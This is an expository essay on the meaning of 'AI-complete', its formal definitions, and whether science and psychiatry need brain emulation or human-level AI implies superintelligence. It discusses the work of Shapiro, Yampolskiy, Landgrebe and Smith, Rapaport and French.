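# Do AI-complete tasks require emulating the human brain, and does human-level AI imply superintelligence?

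## The two claims and the terms they use

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a task AI-complete if they think a machine would need human-like general intelligence to do it. The term began as laboratory slang in the 1980s for problems such as understanding ordinary language, and has since entered arguments about which human work machines can take over, and when. One claim in these arguments is that machines won't be able to do scientific research or psychiatry until someone can copy the workings of a human brain in software. Another is that machines far more intelligent than any human should follow soon after human-level ones, because computers can run faster than brains.

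Set out in steps, the claim about science and psychiatry (the emulation argument) runs:

1. Science and psychiatry are AI-complete.
2. A machine can do an AI-complete task only by emulating a human brain, that is, by reproducing the brain's internal process as well as its results.
3. Therefore nobody will automate science or psychiatry until brain emulation works.

The claim about what follows human-level machines (the speed argument) runs:

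1. Human-level AI will exist one day.
2. A computer can run it faster than a brain works.
3. Therefore superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field, will follow quickly.

A person can accept either argument and reject the other, but the two can also be combined. If emulation were the only way to reach human-level AI, the first such AI would be a copied brain, and its owners could then speed it up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described that case in a 2005 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). The copy would start out functionally identical to the original brain but could run much faster.

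### Where "AI-complete" comes from

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the theory of how much time and memory computations need. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, even if finding one seems to take very long, as with fitting a school's lessons into a timetable without clashes. An NP problem is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other NP problem into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them.

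The credit to Montalvo comes from a footnote in John Mallery's *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988), a paper on AI in international relations. Mallery explained there that an AI-complete problem is as difficult as "making computers as intelligent as people". The footnote belongs to a passage on programs that analyse political texts. Mallery's program had worked through more than a hundred pages written by people playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game of cooperation and betrayal, but it could read only restricted, literal English. Mallery wrote that understanding text in general was AI-complete, so a full solution might be quite distant.

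Erik Mueller had used the term a year earlier, in a 1987 dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, about a program that daydreams. Mueller called daydreaming one more AI-complete problem, and took this to mean that solving any one problem in AI would solve all the others. In March 1991 the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, added an entry for the term. The entry defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution presupposes "the synthesis of a human-level intelligence" or, in other words, one that is "just too hard". Its examples are building a system that can see as well as a human and building one that can understand and speak a language as well as a human. According to the entry, every attempt up to 1991 had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence these problems seemed to require, even though they look like separate modules that engineers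 could build one at a time. A later version of the entry keeps the sentence about failed attempts but changes the date to 2003.

These early uses differ slightly. In the slang glossary, solving the vision problem requires first building a human-level intelligence. In Mueller's definition, solving vision would also solve everything else. The emulation argument depends only on the glossary's weaker sense. If science requires general intelligence, a machine without it cannot do science, whether or not a machine that could do science would also be good at everything else.

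The computer scientist Stuart Shapiro used the two-way sense in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from the 1990s. He called an area of research AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to "producing a generally intelligent computer program", and he listed six such areas: natural language, problem solving and search, knowledge representation and reasoning, learning, vision, and robotics.

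He argues that a complete natural language system would be a complete intelligent system, because people have put virtually all human knowledge into language, or could do so, and research had found that a program needs encyclopedic knowledge to understand language at all. The ultimate learning machine would acquire general intelligence by learning it. A robot that copes with new circumstances has to solve problems and learn. Vision qualifies if one takes "interpreting" an image broadly enough, but a program that only has to tell cats from dogs needs much less. Whether a task counts as AI-complete therefore depends a good deal on how broadly one defines it.

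Shapiro's list includes neither science nor psychiatry. The closest entry to science is learning, which for him ranges from rote memorising to designing and analysing experiments. His entries are areas of AI research, while the emulation argument applies "AI-complete" to professions, each of which involves many tasks. Current informal usage is loose enough to allow this. The discussion forum LessWrong defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution is equivalent to creating artificial general intelligence, but adds that people mostly use the term to convey how hard a problem seems. Exact definitions have also been attempted, and they add their own conditions.

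### Simulation and emulation

A person and a pocket calculator asked to add 47 and 38 will both answer 85. The person adds 7 and 8, writes down the 5, carries the 1 and then adds the tens. The calculator stores the two numbers as patterns of zeros and ones and passes them through logic circuits. It simulates the person's addition, which means it produces the same output by a different internal method. A program that emulated the person would follow the person's own steps, and would also slow down on longer sums and sometimes forget to carry the 1.

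Shapiro made nearly the same distinction between two goals of AI research. Computational psychology, as he called it, aims to create programs that use the same algorithms and data structures as the human mind, and even make mistakes where people tend to. Machine intelligence aims to get a task done with any technique that helps, including ones no human uses. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules to a narrow field, were examples of machine intelligence. As Mallery stressed, they copied the outward behaviour of experts but did not capture how experts solve problems internally.

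Writers often use "emulation" and "simulation" interchangeably, and "emulation" also doesn't specify how much detail the copy must keep. Bostrom considered a program that models each of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons separately, and another that replaces every group of a thousand neurons with a component that does the same job but needs less computation. The second program would emulate the brain at the scale of the groups but only simulate what goes on inside them. Any claim that a task requires emulation must therefore specify the scale, whether regions of the brain, cells, or the chemistry within cells.

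It is also ambiguous whose brain the machine would reproduce. Whole brain emulation means software that reproduces one particular brain from a detailed scan of its structure. Bostrom discussed this as mind uploading, but most of his paper concerns a less demanding approach. Engineers would learn the brain's basic principles, meaning its learning rules and its structure at birth, and build a machine on them without modelling the brain in a biologically realistic way. Such a machine would need years of experience, as a child does, whereas an uploaded scientist would already have a scientist's knowledge. Artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI systems, follow the brain even more loosely. They borrow the idea of many simple connected units, but engineers usually train them with backpropagation, which Bostrom described as biologically unrealistic. If these networks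 counted as emulations, the emulation argument would rule out very little, so its second premise is interesting only if "emulation" is defined more strictly.

### Human-level AI

Human-level AI is AI that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they do. Authors differ on which people and which work count.

The choice of person matters little for language, because Shapiro's standard for a language program was the competence of a native speaker, and nearly everyone is a native speaker of some language. It matters much more in science, because the average adult cannot do research and the best researchers are far ahead of the average researcher. In psychiatry, professionals also disagree about what a correct answer is. In *Will artificial intelligence eventually replace psychiatrists?*, a debate in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* (Brown, Story and colleagues, 2019), the side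 that expected replacement spoke of machines "measurably as effective as human psychiatrists". The other side replied that psychiatrists often disagree over a diagnosis, which leaves no ground truth to score a machine against.

The range of work is just as open. An AI might match people in one job, in most jobs or in all of them, and even a single job involves several tasks. The doubters in that debate divided a psychiatrist's work into doing an initial evaluation, building trust, telling similar disorders apart, choosing a treatment, and monitoring its benefits and side effects. A system could match a good psychiatrist at choosing drugs but be hopeless at winning a patient's trust. Whether it has reached human level in psychiatry then depends partly on how "human level" is defined.

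The speed argument also depends on how an author defines human-level AI. With a low bar, such as the average adult in most office work, human-level AI arrives early, but a faster version of it is still far from outperforming the best physicists. If the bar is the best expert in every field, human-level AI arrives later and is already close to superintelligence, because no single person has ever been the best at everything. People who disagree about how quickly superintelligence would follow may have different definitions of human-level AI in mind.

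### Superintelligence

In 1998 Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. The definition allows any physical basis, such as a single computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and does not require consciousness. It excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and, although they can do things no individual can, they do worse than one person at many tasks. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation.

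The same paper uses the phrase "weak superintelligence" for an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain that is much faster. Strong superintelligence, in its terms, is functionally superior to human intelligence as well as faster. In a later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), he replaced this pair with three forms:

- Speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster.
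- Collective superintelligence consists of a large number of lesser intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, much as human thinking differs from that of other animals.

The collective form partly relaxes the older exclusion of groups. Today's companies and research communities still do not qualify, but much larger and better organised ones might.

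The speed argument has a gap, because its premises are about how fast a mind runs, while its conclusion, under the 1998 definition, is about how smart the mind is. It needs a further premise, that a human-level mind run fast enough outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Someone willing to call a merely fast mind superintelligent can skip this premise, but their conclusion is more modest. The argument also needs a figure for "quickly". Bostrom assumed that computers double in speed every 18 months, in which case an AI that starts at the pace of a brain is eight times as fast after four and a half years. He also expected rapid progress because AI systems would help to build better AI systems. That could happen without any gain in raw speed, so evidence for it is not automatically evidence for the speed argument.

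### What would count for and against each claim

According to the emulation argument, no machine that works unlike a brain will ever do all of a scientist's or a psychiatrist's job. One machine that did the job without working like a brain would refute the argument. If that machine were generally intelligent, the premise that AI-complete tasks require emulation would be false. If it failed at other ordinary human work, the job would not be AI-complete.

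Evidence in favour would have to build up more slowly. Systems might master pieces of the work for decades without managing the whole job, and designs closer to the brain might get further than the rest. Showing that some ability essential to science depends on a particular detail of how brains work would be stronger evidence. If AI psychiatrists merely failed to find patients, that would prove little, because, as Brown and colleagues allow, patients may want human doctors simply because they are human. Neither side of that debate appealed to AI-completeness or to brain emulation.

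The test is fair only if people agree beforehand which tasks are AI-complete. Otherwise, someone could defend the emulation argument against any result by removing each task from the list as soon as a machine does it. Shapiro described how people in the field tend to stop counting a problem as AI once it is solved. James Slagle's program SAINT counted as AI when it solved integration problems at the level of first-year calculus students, but once better programs were on sale, many people no longer regarded them as AI.

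The speed argument would gain support if more computing speed alone took existing systems from the level of competent people to well beyond the best ones in many unrelated fields. It would lose support if extra speed stopped helping at some point, so that a competent mind that couldn't solve a problem in a year couldn't solve it in a thousand years either. Much also depends on how often a faster mind would have to wait for events in the outside world. A psychiatrist who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait several weeks to learn whether an antidepressant is working. Finally, the first human-level systems might be so expensive to run that nobody could afford to speed them up for years, in which case superintelligence could still follow, but not quickly.

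## What the formal definitions of AI-complete require

Since 2003, computer scientists have tried several times to define "AI-complete", originally slang, as a class of problems. Most define the class by what people can solve. The argument that these problems require brain emulation also has to link the class to that method, so it matters whether any definition mentions how a solver works internally.

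### Hardness by agreement

The first attempt at a formal definition came from computer security. Websites needed to keep out programs that signed up for thousands of email accounts or stuffed online polls. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, proposed tests that most people pass and current programs fail, such as typing out a distorted word. To state what makes such a test secure, they defined an AI problem as a set of instances (the distorted images), a probability distribution over them, and a function that gives the correct answer to each. Some fraction of humanity must answer correctly more often than a chosen threshold, δ. The problem is hard if no current program reaches δ within a time limit, τ, and "the AI community agrees it is hard" to find one that does.

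The time limit applies only to programs. People may take as long as they like, even if finishing would take hundreds of years. A problem also stops being hard in this sense once someone writes a program that solves it within the limit. Von Ahn and colleagues expected this to happen, since many AI researchers already believed that every hard AI problem would be solved eventually. In *AI-Completeness* (2020), the philosopher Kristina Šekrst describes a neural network that later read the distorted words on a number of sites with 100% accuracy, taking about a twentieth of a second per word on an ordinary computer. The network could do little else. A narrow program can therefore solve a problem that was hard by this definition, which makes "hard" a much weaker label than "AI-complete".

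### People as part of the computation

Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir took another approach in *Towards a Theory of AI Completeness* (2007). Their motive, as Amir explains in *Hard Problems for Artificial Intelligence, Easy Problems for Humans*, was that AI research had struggled with judgements people make at once, such as whether a picture of a chair makes sense or shows the chair hanging in mid-air. They added a person to the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This human-assisted Turing machine can pass a question to the person and continue with the answer. In complexity theory, an oracle is a component that returns answers with no account of how it finds them, so the person in this model is a human oracle.

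The simplest oracle answers certain kinds of question correctly in a single step. According to a summary by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), Shahaf and Amir also described oracles that need more time for longer questions, are right only with some probability, or do better when paid.

The model measures the human's effort and the machine's effort separately. *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems* (Crouser, Ottley and Chang, 2013) retells an example from Shahaf and Amir. A computer has to divide 1,000 samples into two classes. Each sample has a number, and all those above some cut-off belong to one class. The computer doesn't know the cut-off, but a person can classify any sample correctly. Asking the person about every sample takes 1,000 answers. If the computer first sorts the samples by number and asks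 about the middle one, the answer settles half of the list, and repeating this on the remaining half finishes the job in about ten answers. For n samples, the human's work falls from n answers to about log n, while the computer does about n log n steps of sorting.

Šekrst gives the corresponding figures for a Turing test of n sentences. If the person remembers the conversation, both sides do work proportional to n. If the machine has to resend the whole conversation at every turn, its work grows with n², because it sends one sentence, then two, then three. If the person also has to reread everything each time, their work grows with n² too.

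Crouser and colleagues point out that real people, unlike oracles, get tired, make mistakes, and may want more information before they answer. An oracle that takes a question and returns an answer cannot ask questions of its own. This limits it as a model of psychiatry, where much of the work is choosing what to ask the patient next.

*A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems* (Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz, 2010) sorts problems by the intelligence they require. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with general rather than narrow abilities.) In Yampolskiy's summary, a problem is AGI-bound if it requires human-level intelligence, AGI-hard if it is at least as hard as any AGI-bound problem, and non-AGI-bound if it is of no interest to AGI researchers. These classes come close to the slang meaning of AI-complete and share its weakness. To show that science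 is AGI-bound, someone would first have to show that it requires human-level intelligence, which is the point in dispute.

### Yampolskiy's three classes

Yampolskiy's definition follows NP-completeness most closely. His human oracle is a function that takes a string of characters and returns another string, which people produce. One version, HumanBest, can do anything that any human can do, so it amounts to the union of all human minds. The other, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds. A computer may convert the input into a form that people can take in, for instance by playing a string of bits as a video, but it may not help in any other way.

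Any problem that the human oracle can solve counts as an AI problem. Three definitions follow:

- **AI-complete:** a problem C is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into C.
- **AI-hard:** a problem H is AI-hard if and only if at least one AI-complete problem reduces to H in polynomial time.
- **AI-easy:** a problem X is AI-easy if and only if a computer with an oracle for some AI problem could solve X in polynomial time.

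An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, n. A program that needs n² hours takes 100 hours when n is 10 and 400 hours when n is 20. One that needs 2ⁿ hours takes about 43 days when n is 10 and almost 120 years when n is 20. A reduction is a procedure for solving one problem using a solver for another, usually by rewriting each instance of the first as an instance of the second.

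The name "AI-easy" is misleading. It means that a problem is not much harder than something people can do, whether or not any existing machine can solve it. Every AI-complete problem is also AI-easy, because a computer with an oracle for the problem can pass the question to the oracle. The term "AI problem" is similarly broad and includes adding 47 and 38, since people can do that.

### One question through the reductions

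Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. The proof has two parts, and the question "Can I carry soup home in a sieve?" can illustrate both.

The Turing test has to be an AI problem, meaning one that the human oracle can solve. It is, because the oracle gives human answers by definition. Every other AI problem must also convert into a Turing test. Suppose the other problem is to answer questions about household objects, with the soup question as its input and "no" as its correct output. The conversion makes the input the judge's next question and the output the reply that the judge expects. A machine that can pass any Turing test will answer as a person would, perhaps with "No, it would run out through the holes", which contains the solution. Copying the question into the conversation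 takes very little time, so the conversion is fast enough.

Once one problem is known to be AI-complete, a shorter way to prove that another is AI-complete is to show that it is an AI problem and that a solver for it could be used to pass the Turing test. Suppose a program could answer questions perfectly. When the judge types the soup question, a small go-between program forwards it and types back the answer. If the judge then asks "And if it's frozen?", the go-between must also send the earlier exchange, because the new question makes no sense alone. Yampolskiy makes including this context a condition of the result. Without it, he writes, machines of the time could already do question answering, and he cites IBM's Watson, which had performed remarkably well against human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

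The next link leads to speech understanding. Text-to-speech software reads the soup question aloud, and a perfect speech-understanding program answers it. Such a program could therefore do everything the question-answering program does, including passing the Turing test. Shahaf and Amir had already used text-to-speech software this way to convert the problem of understanding language in general into the problem of understanding speech.

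This link holds only if understanding speech includes responding to it. A perfect dictation program would transcribe the recording as "Can I carry soup home in a sieve?" without answering the question. As with Shapiro's remarks on vision, the result depends on how broadly one defines the task.

### Why chess is out and programming is AI-hard

Yampolskiy suggests a rule of thumb for other problems, which is to ask whether any question from a Turing test could be written as an instance of the problem, and whether a solution to that instance would answer the question. Chess fails because a starting position on a standard board can't encode enough information. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so a position carries at most 237 bits. The soup question alone takes 264 bits at eight bits per character, and a whole conversation takes many thousands. A chess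 program therefore can't be given the judge's questions, even though the best ones beat every human player.

Yampolskiy defines programming as turning a description in ordinary language into working code that meets all the stated and unstated requirements. A perfect programmer could be used to pass the Turing test. For each remark by the judge, one would ask it for a program that replies as an average human would, and then run that program. The Turing test therefore reduces to programming, which makes programming AI-hard. Yampolskiy does not call it AI-complete, because some assignments may be beyond the human oracle. His example is writing a program that passes the Turing test, which nobody had done by 2012. People have since built programs that pass versions of the test, but there are surely other programs that people can describe and cannot write, so the classification doesn't depend on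 that example.

The same reasoning would make science AI-hard but not AI-complete. Some scientific questions are beyond every living person, so science as a whole is not an AI problem in the paper's sense. But a machine that could answer every scientific question could also pass the Turing test, because psychology includes questions such as "What would an average person reply if asked about soup and sieves?" If AI-complete tasks required emulating the brain, AI-hard tasks would too, since a machine that can do an AI-hard task can be used to do an AI-complete one.

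However, the classification describes a machine that solves every possible instance, and a scientist's job is far narrower. A machine could do all the work of a good chemist without being able to predict what people say about soup. A proof that science in the widest sense is AI-hard is therefore little evidence that a particular scientific profession is.

### What follows for emulation

None of these definitions specifies what happens inside the solver. Crouser and colleagues call the human oracle a black box, and Yampolskiy's version is a function from strings to strings. An emulated brain and a completely unfamiliar kind of program would count equally as solvers if they gave the same answers. Calling a task AI-complete therefore does not imply that it requires emulation. That claim needs a separate argument that no other mechanism could produce the same answers.

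The early work mentions the brain once. Von Ahn and colleagues note that, on a mechanistic view, the human brain is itself a program, so nobody can prove that programs must fail a test that humans pass. This remark gives one example of a mechanism that works and leaves open how many others there are, so it doesn't imply that a program must emulate the brain.

Yampolskiy (2013) later added a separate class for internal states, called C-complete, short for consciousness-complete. Šekrst explains that the oracle for this class takes the same kind of input as the AI-complete oracle but produces only a new internal state, with no output. Feeling pain, as opposed to knowing about it, would be an example. Someone who believes that a psychiatrist has to feel something of what the patient feels would need to argue that psychiatry is C-complete, not just AI-complete.

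Of the three aims of AI research described in Shapiro's encyclopedia article, only computational psychology requires the mind's own methods. It copies the way people think, so a program's results in psychologists' experiments on people should fall within the range of human variation. Machine intelligence allows any technique that gets the task done. Computational philosophy tries to understand human-level intelligent behaviour as a procedure that a computer could carry out, whether or not the human mind uses that procedure or even could. Shapiro rephrases this goal as the question "Is intelligence a computable function?" Programs in computational philosophy may do some tasks better than any person.

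In studying vision, a computational psychologist asks how the human visual system uses the light falling on the retina to identify objects. A computational philosopher asks how any intelligent being could use light on a flat grid to tell one solid object from another, a question that could have many answers. Only computational psychology requires finding the algorithms the human mind uses. Someone who wants a machine to find new drugs or treat depression is pursuing machine intelligence, and emulation is one of many possible techniques for that.

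### Weak points in the formalism

HumanBest sets a much higher standard than the phrase "human-level" suggests. A machine that matched it would speak every living language, play chess like the world champion and do physics like the best physicist. Yampolskiy (2021) observes in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that people cannot combine their abilities in this way, though an AI could in theory. Such a machine would surpass every individual who has ever lived, but it would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires it to be much better than the best human in each field.

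The machine would also give itself away in a Turing test if it answered as well as it could. The 2021 paper uses the example of 317 × 913, which most people cannot work out in their heads. A judge who typed the question and immediately received "289,421" would suspect a machine. To pass, the machine would have to pause, give a wrong answer or say it didn't know. Researchers call such deliberate limits artificial stupidity.

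This is a problem for the proof that the Turing test is AI-complete. Some people can multiply three-digit numbers in their heads, so the multiplication is an AI problem under HumanBest. According to the proof, a machine that passes the Turing test will solve it, but a machine can pass while declining to do the multiplication. Switching to HumanAverage removes the mismatch, because the oracle and the test then require the same ordinary answers. However, the average person cannot do research in physics or choose an antidepressant, so much of science and psychiatry would no longer count as AI problems. The 2012 paper doesn't consistently specify one oracle. It defines an AI problem using only the term "Human Oracle", while its reduction for programming uses the reply of an "average human".

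A more basic objection is that nobody has shown how a solver for one of these tasks would yield solvers for the others. A reduction between NP-complete problems can rewrite a school timetabling problem as a map of cities, so that a program built only to plan routes can solve it. The soup question, by contrast, was passed unchanged from household reasoning to the Turing test, then to question answering and to speech. At each stage, the solver could answer it only because the task was defined so that its solver could answer any question.

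The reduction is missing for tasks that don't have that ability built in. No one has explained how to use a program that understands language perfectly to build one that proves theorems or does philosophy. One could try to teach the first program as one teaches a child, but that assumes it can learn new skills as well as understand sentences. A perfect translation program would be even less obviously useful, because it would respond to the soup question by translating it into French.

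The objection is strongest against the sense of AI-complete in which solving one problem solves them all. The emulation argument doesn't need that sense, but without it the argument loses the support that a proof by reduction would have given it. It then rests on the observation that science and general intelligence are both hard to build, which doesn't show that they are the same problem.

Even a valid reduction may fail with the imperfect solvers that engineers build. A speech program might be right 99% of the time on ordinary telephone calls but do much worse when a synthetic voice reads out a Turing test judge's trick questions. The 2003 definition allowed for this by including a probability distribution over instances, which the 2012 definitions leave out. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) brings the distribution back, defining AGI relative to a family of tasks, their distribution,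 a performance measure and a resource budget. Majumdar proves that, under this definition, no form of AGI is independent of the distribution of tasks, and that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can turn a system that qualifies into one that doesn't. A claim that science "requires general intelligence" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which tasks the system must be able to do and how well.

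Šekrst is less troubled by imperfect solvers, because people are imperfect too. Finding the shortest round trip through many points is hard (its yes-or-no version is NP-complete), yet people in experiments drew routes close to the best known ones. Training a neural network is also hard in theory. Deciding whether any settings produce the right outputs is NP-complete even for a three-node network, but engineers train far larger networks well enough. On this view, a machine can match people at an AI-complete problem without solving it exactly.

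Šekrst draws on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument to question whether a machine that solved AI-complete problems would really understand anything. Searle imagined a computer that follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that Chinese speakers mistake it for another Chinese speaker. He argued that following such rules is not the same as understanding the language. Šekrst concludes that solving AI-complete problems would certainly count as weak AI, which simulates understanding, but leaves open whether it would count as strong AI, which has it. Her doubt doesn't limit what a machine can do, since the computer in Searle's example still gives the right answers. It also gives brain emulation no advantage over other methods, because an emulated brain is a symbol-manipulating program too.

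## Arguments that science and psychiatry need an emulated brain

The formal definitions of AI-completeness don't specify how a solver must work internally. The claim that only an emulated brain could do science or psychiatry therefore needs a separate argument that every other kind of machine would fail. Philosophers, computer scientists and psychiatrists have made several arguments that might support this claim, although most of them were defending a different conclusion.

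### A route to AI, or the only route

The philosopher David Chalmers made a well-known argument about brain emulation in 2010, but it doesn't supply that reason. Fabiano, in *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, gives its steps:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

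Defeaters are events that would prevent this, such as a global catastrophe. According to Fabiano, people argue most about whether an emulated brain could be conscious and, if not, whether it could still be intelligent.

The third step makes emulation a sufficient route to AI. Chalmers needs the statement that if people have emulated a human brain, then a machine does human-level intellectual work. The claim that science and psychiatry must wait for brain emulation depends on the converse, that if a machine does human-level intellectual work, then people have emulated a human brain. That would make emulation a necessary route. Neither statement implies the other. Flying is sufficient to get from London to Paris, for example, but it isn't necessary, because trains go there too.

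Human brains already do science and psychiatry, so a good enough copy of one should be able to do them too, if anyone can build it. No other approach has this advantage, which makes it easy to confuse the claim that emulation would be sufficient with the claim that it is necessary. The argument doesn't show whether another approach would also work.

The difference matters most if emulation turns out to be too hard. The second step of Chalmers's argument would then fail, but human-level AI might still arrive by another route, unless emulation is necessary for it.

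### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, do hold that emulation is necessary. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport, who works at the same university, took the argument of their first edition apart step by step. In the version that Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, gives, it runs roughly as follows:

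1. The only way to engineer technology with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The human brain is a complex system.
4. Nobody can model a complex system well enough to predict it in this way.
5. Therefore general AI is impossible, and so is any AI that exceeds human intelligence.

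The third and fourth premises depend on a special sense of "complex". Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", which follow strict rules, so we can predict them almost exactly with mathematics. A complex system is non-ergodic, meaning that averaging over space and time loses information about it. It is also non-Markovian, meaning that its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. A conversation has both properties. When a patient says "the usual thing happened", the meaning may depend on a remark from three weeks earlier, and averaging over everyone who has used those words won't reveal it. Simon (2023), in a critical essay on the book, calls the claim about modelling complex systems the linchpin of the argument.

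In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith keep the core argument, also apply it to large language models such as ChatGPT, and add a chapter on the status of physics before the chapters on complex systems.

Landgrebe and Smith are more pessimistic than proponents of the emulation argument, who can still expect a machine psychiatrist one day. Landgrebe and Smith agree that emulating a brain is the only way to get one, but they believe that nobody will ever do it.

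### Rapaport's replies

Rapaport questions the first premise. He treats simulation and emulation as two ends of a spectrum. Many AI researchers, perhaps most, aim only for simulation, and he sees no proof that general intelligence needs more. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that we can't reach the moon because a ladder is the only way there and no ladder can be long enough, when a rocket could make the trip.

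It isn't clear how strict Landgrebe and Smith's premise is. They define an emulation as the imitation of an entity's behaviour by means of another entity. Rapaport places this near the strict end of the spectrum, but the definition doesn't mention internal processes. If imitating behaviour is enough, the premise is plausible, because a machine that does a psychiatrist's job must behave much as a good psychiatrist does, but it doesn't support the claim that the machine needs a copied brain. The premise supports that claim only if it means that the machine must reproduce the brain's own processes, and this stricter version needs a separate argument. Landgrebe and Smith say that they reject the alternatives to emulation later in the book. Rapaport thinks they show there, at best, that neural networks trained on statistics won't be enough by themselves, which leaves other designs and combinations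 open.

He also asks whose brain the machine would have to reproduce. No generic human brain exists, so an exact emulation would have to copy a particular person's brain. Stuart Shapiro, whose encyclopedia article listed six AI-complete areas, pointed out to him that human-level intelligence is a range. A machine only has to fall within that range, which it can do without matching anyone in detail.

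Another reply is that imperfect models may be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport would instead compare how many serious accidents the cars and human drivers cause. Self-driving cars might cause some accidents that people never would and still cause fewer in total. Landgrebe and Smith also object that a machine may answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question or fail to understand a pun, but people do both too.

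Models have to leave things out to be useful. A hot-air balloon pilot doesn't calculate the paths of the gas atoms, and that information would only get in the way. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply, writing that even an approximation of a complex system is bound to fail because its results "deviate exponentially from reality".

A machine psychiatrist would need to respond sensibly to patients, but it may not need to reproduce exactly what a particular psychiatrist would have said at a given moment. Similarly, a weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular afternoon two months away, because small errors grow quickly, but it can still produce realistic weather for that time of year.

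The same point counts against the second premise. In a discussion below an article in the magazine The New Atlantis, the physicist Mark Gubrud argued that random chemical events affect brains, so even an identically built brain couldn't predict exactly what the original would do. If emulation required exact prediction, a perfect biological duplicate would not count as an emulation. Engineers who hope to emulate brains have a different goal. *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* (Krzanowski and Krzanowski, 2023) lists the assumptions behind such projects. One is that nobody needs to understand how the brain works as a whole, because it is enough to understand the parts and how they interact, and then run the software.

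Rapaport's remaining reply concerns the word "cannot" in the fourth premise. It might mean that no known mathematics can model a complex system, or that no possible mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second. Their example of such an impossibility is the halting problem, the task of deciding for any program whether it will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every case by showing that assuming one exists leads to a contradiction.

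Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. Landgrebe and Smith survey existing methods that fail and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. In *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), the University at Buffalo's announcement of the book, Smith said the revolution would have to be more significant than the invention of calculus. Rapaport answers that none of our hunter-gatherer ancestors could have imagined calculus either.

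This reply weakens the claim that general AI is impossible, but it does little to weaken the emulation argument, which predicts only a delay. If today's mathematics can't model a brain, people who expect science to wait for brain emulation can expect a longer wait. Their argument still depends on the premise that emulation is the only way.

Landgrebe and Smith also made a more testable claim, about language. They treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for general AI. They argue that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Rapaport remarks in a note that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, though he agrees with them that it doesn't understand what it says. That moves the dispute from what a machine can do to whether doing it counts as mastery. What a machine can do matters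 more to someone who wants to know if it could do a job.

### What a human life leaves behind

Landgrebe and Smith start from the mathematics of the brain, whereas the psychologist Robert French started from the experiences that shape it. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he argued that a machine could pass the Turing test only if it had experienced the world as people have. Over a lifetime, people build a largely unconscious network of associations between concepts. For example, they recognise "butter" as a word faster after reading "bread" than after reading "dog". French called questions that probe this network subcognitive.

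In one of his examples, the judge first asks a number of people to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible the invented word "Flugly" would be as a child's name for a favourite teddy bear, as the surname of an accountant in a W. C. Fields film, and as the surname of a glamorous film star. The judge then asks the two candidates in the Turing test the same questions, along with some 50 to 100 similar ones, and decides that the candidate whose ratings are closer to the average is the human.

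Most people would find the name sweet for a teddy bear and hopeless for the star. French suggests that it brings to mind "snugly" and "cuddly". It also suggests "ugly", but in connection with children that may recall the endearing Ugly Duckling. A machine can't look the word up, because it doesn't exist. Programmers could survey people and enter the answers by hand, but a judge could always invent another word.

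Banning such questions wouldn't help the machine, because ordinary words have the same effect. People asked to rate dry leaves as hiding places remember, or can easily imagine, children hiding in piles of them. French would rate dry leaves about 4 out of 10, although no definition of "dry leaves" mentions hiding. In his 2000 article *Peeking Behind the Screen*, he strengthened his claim, writing that passing a rigorous Turing test would also require a body essentially identical to a human one.

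The computer scientist Peter Turney disagreed, and tried French's questions on a program that had no body or childhood. The program, described in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney 2001), used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to measure how often words appear near each other. For the teddy bear question, it counted the pages that contained both "teddy" and "bear", then calculated the share of those pages on which a word starting with "Flu" appeared within ten words of "bear". Turney had decided in advance to rate the lowest share 1 and the highest 10, and to scale the rest in proportion.

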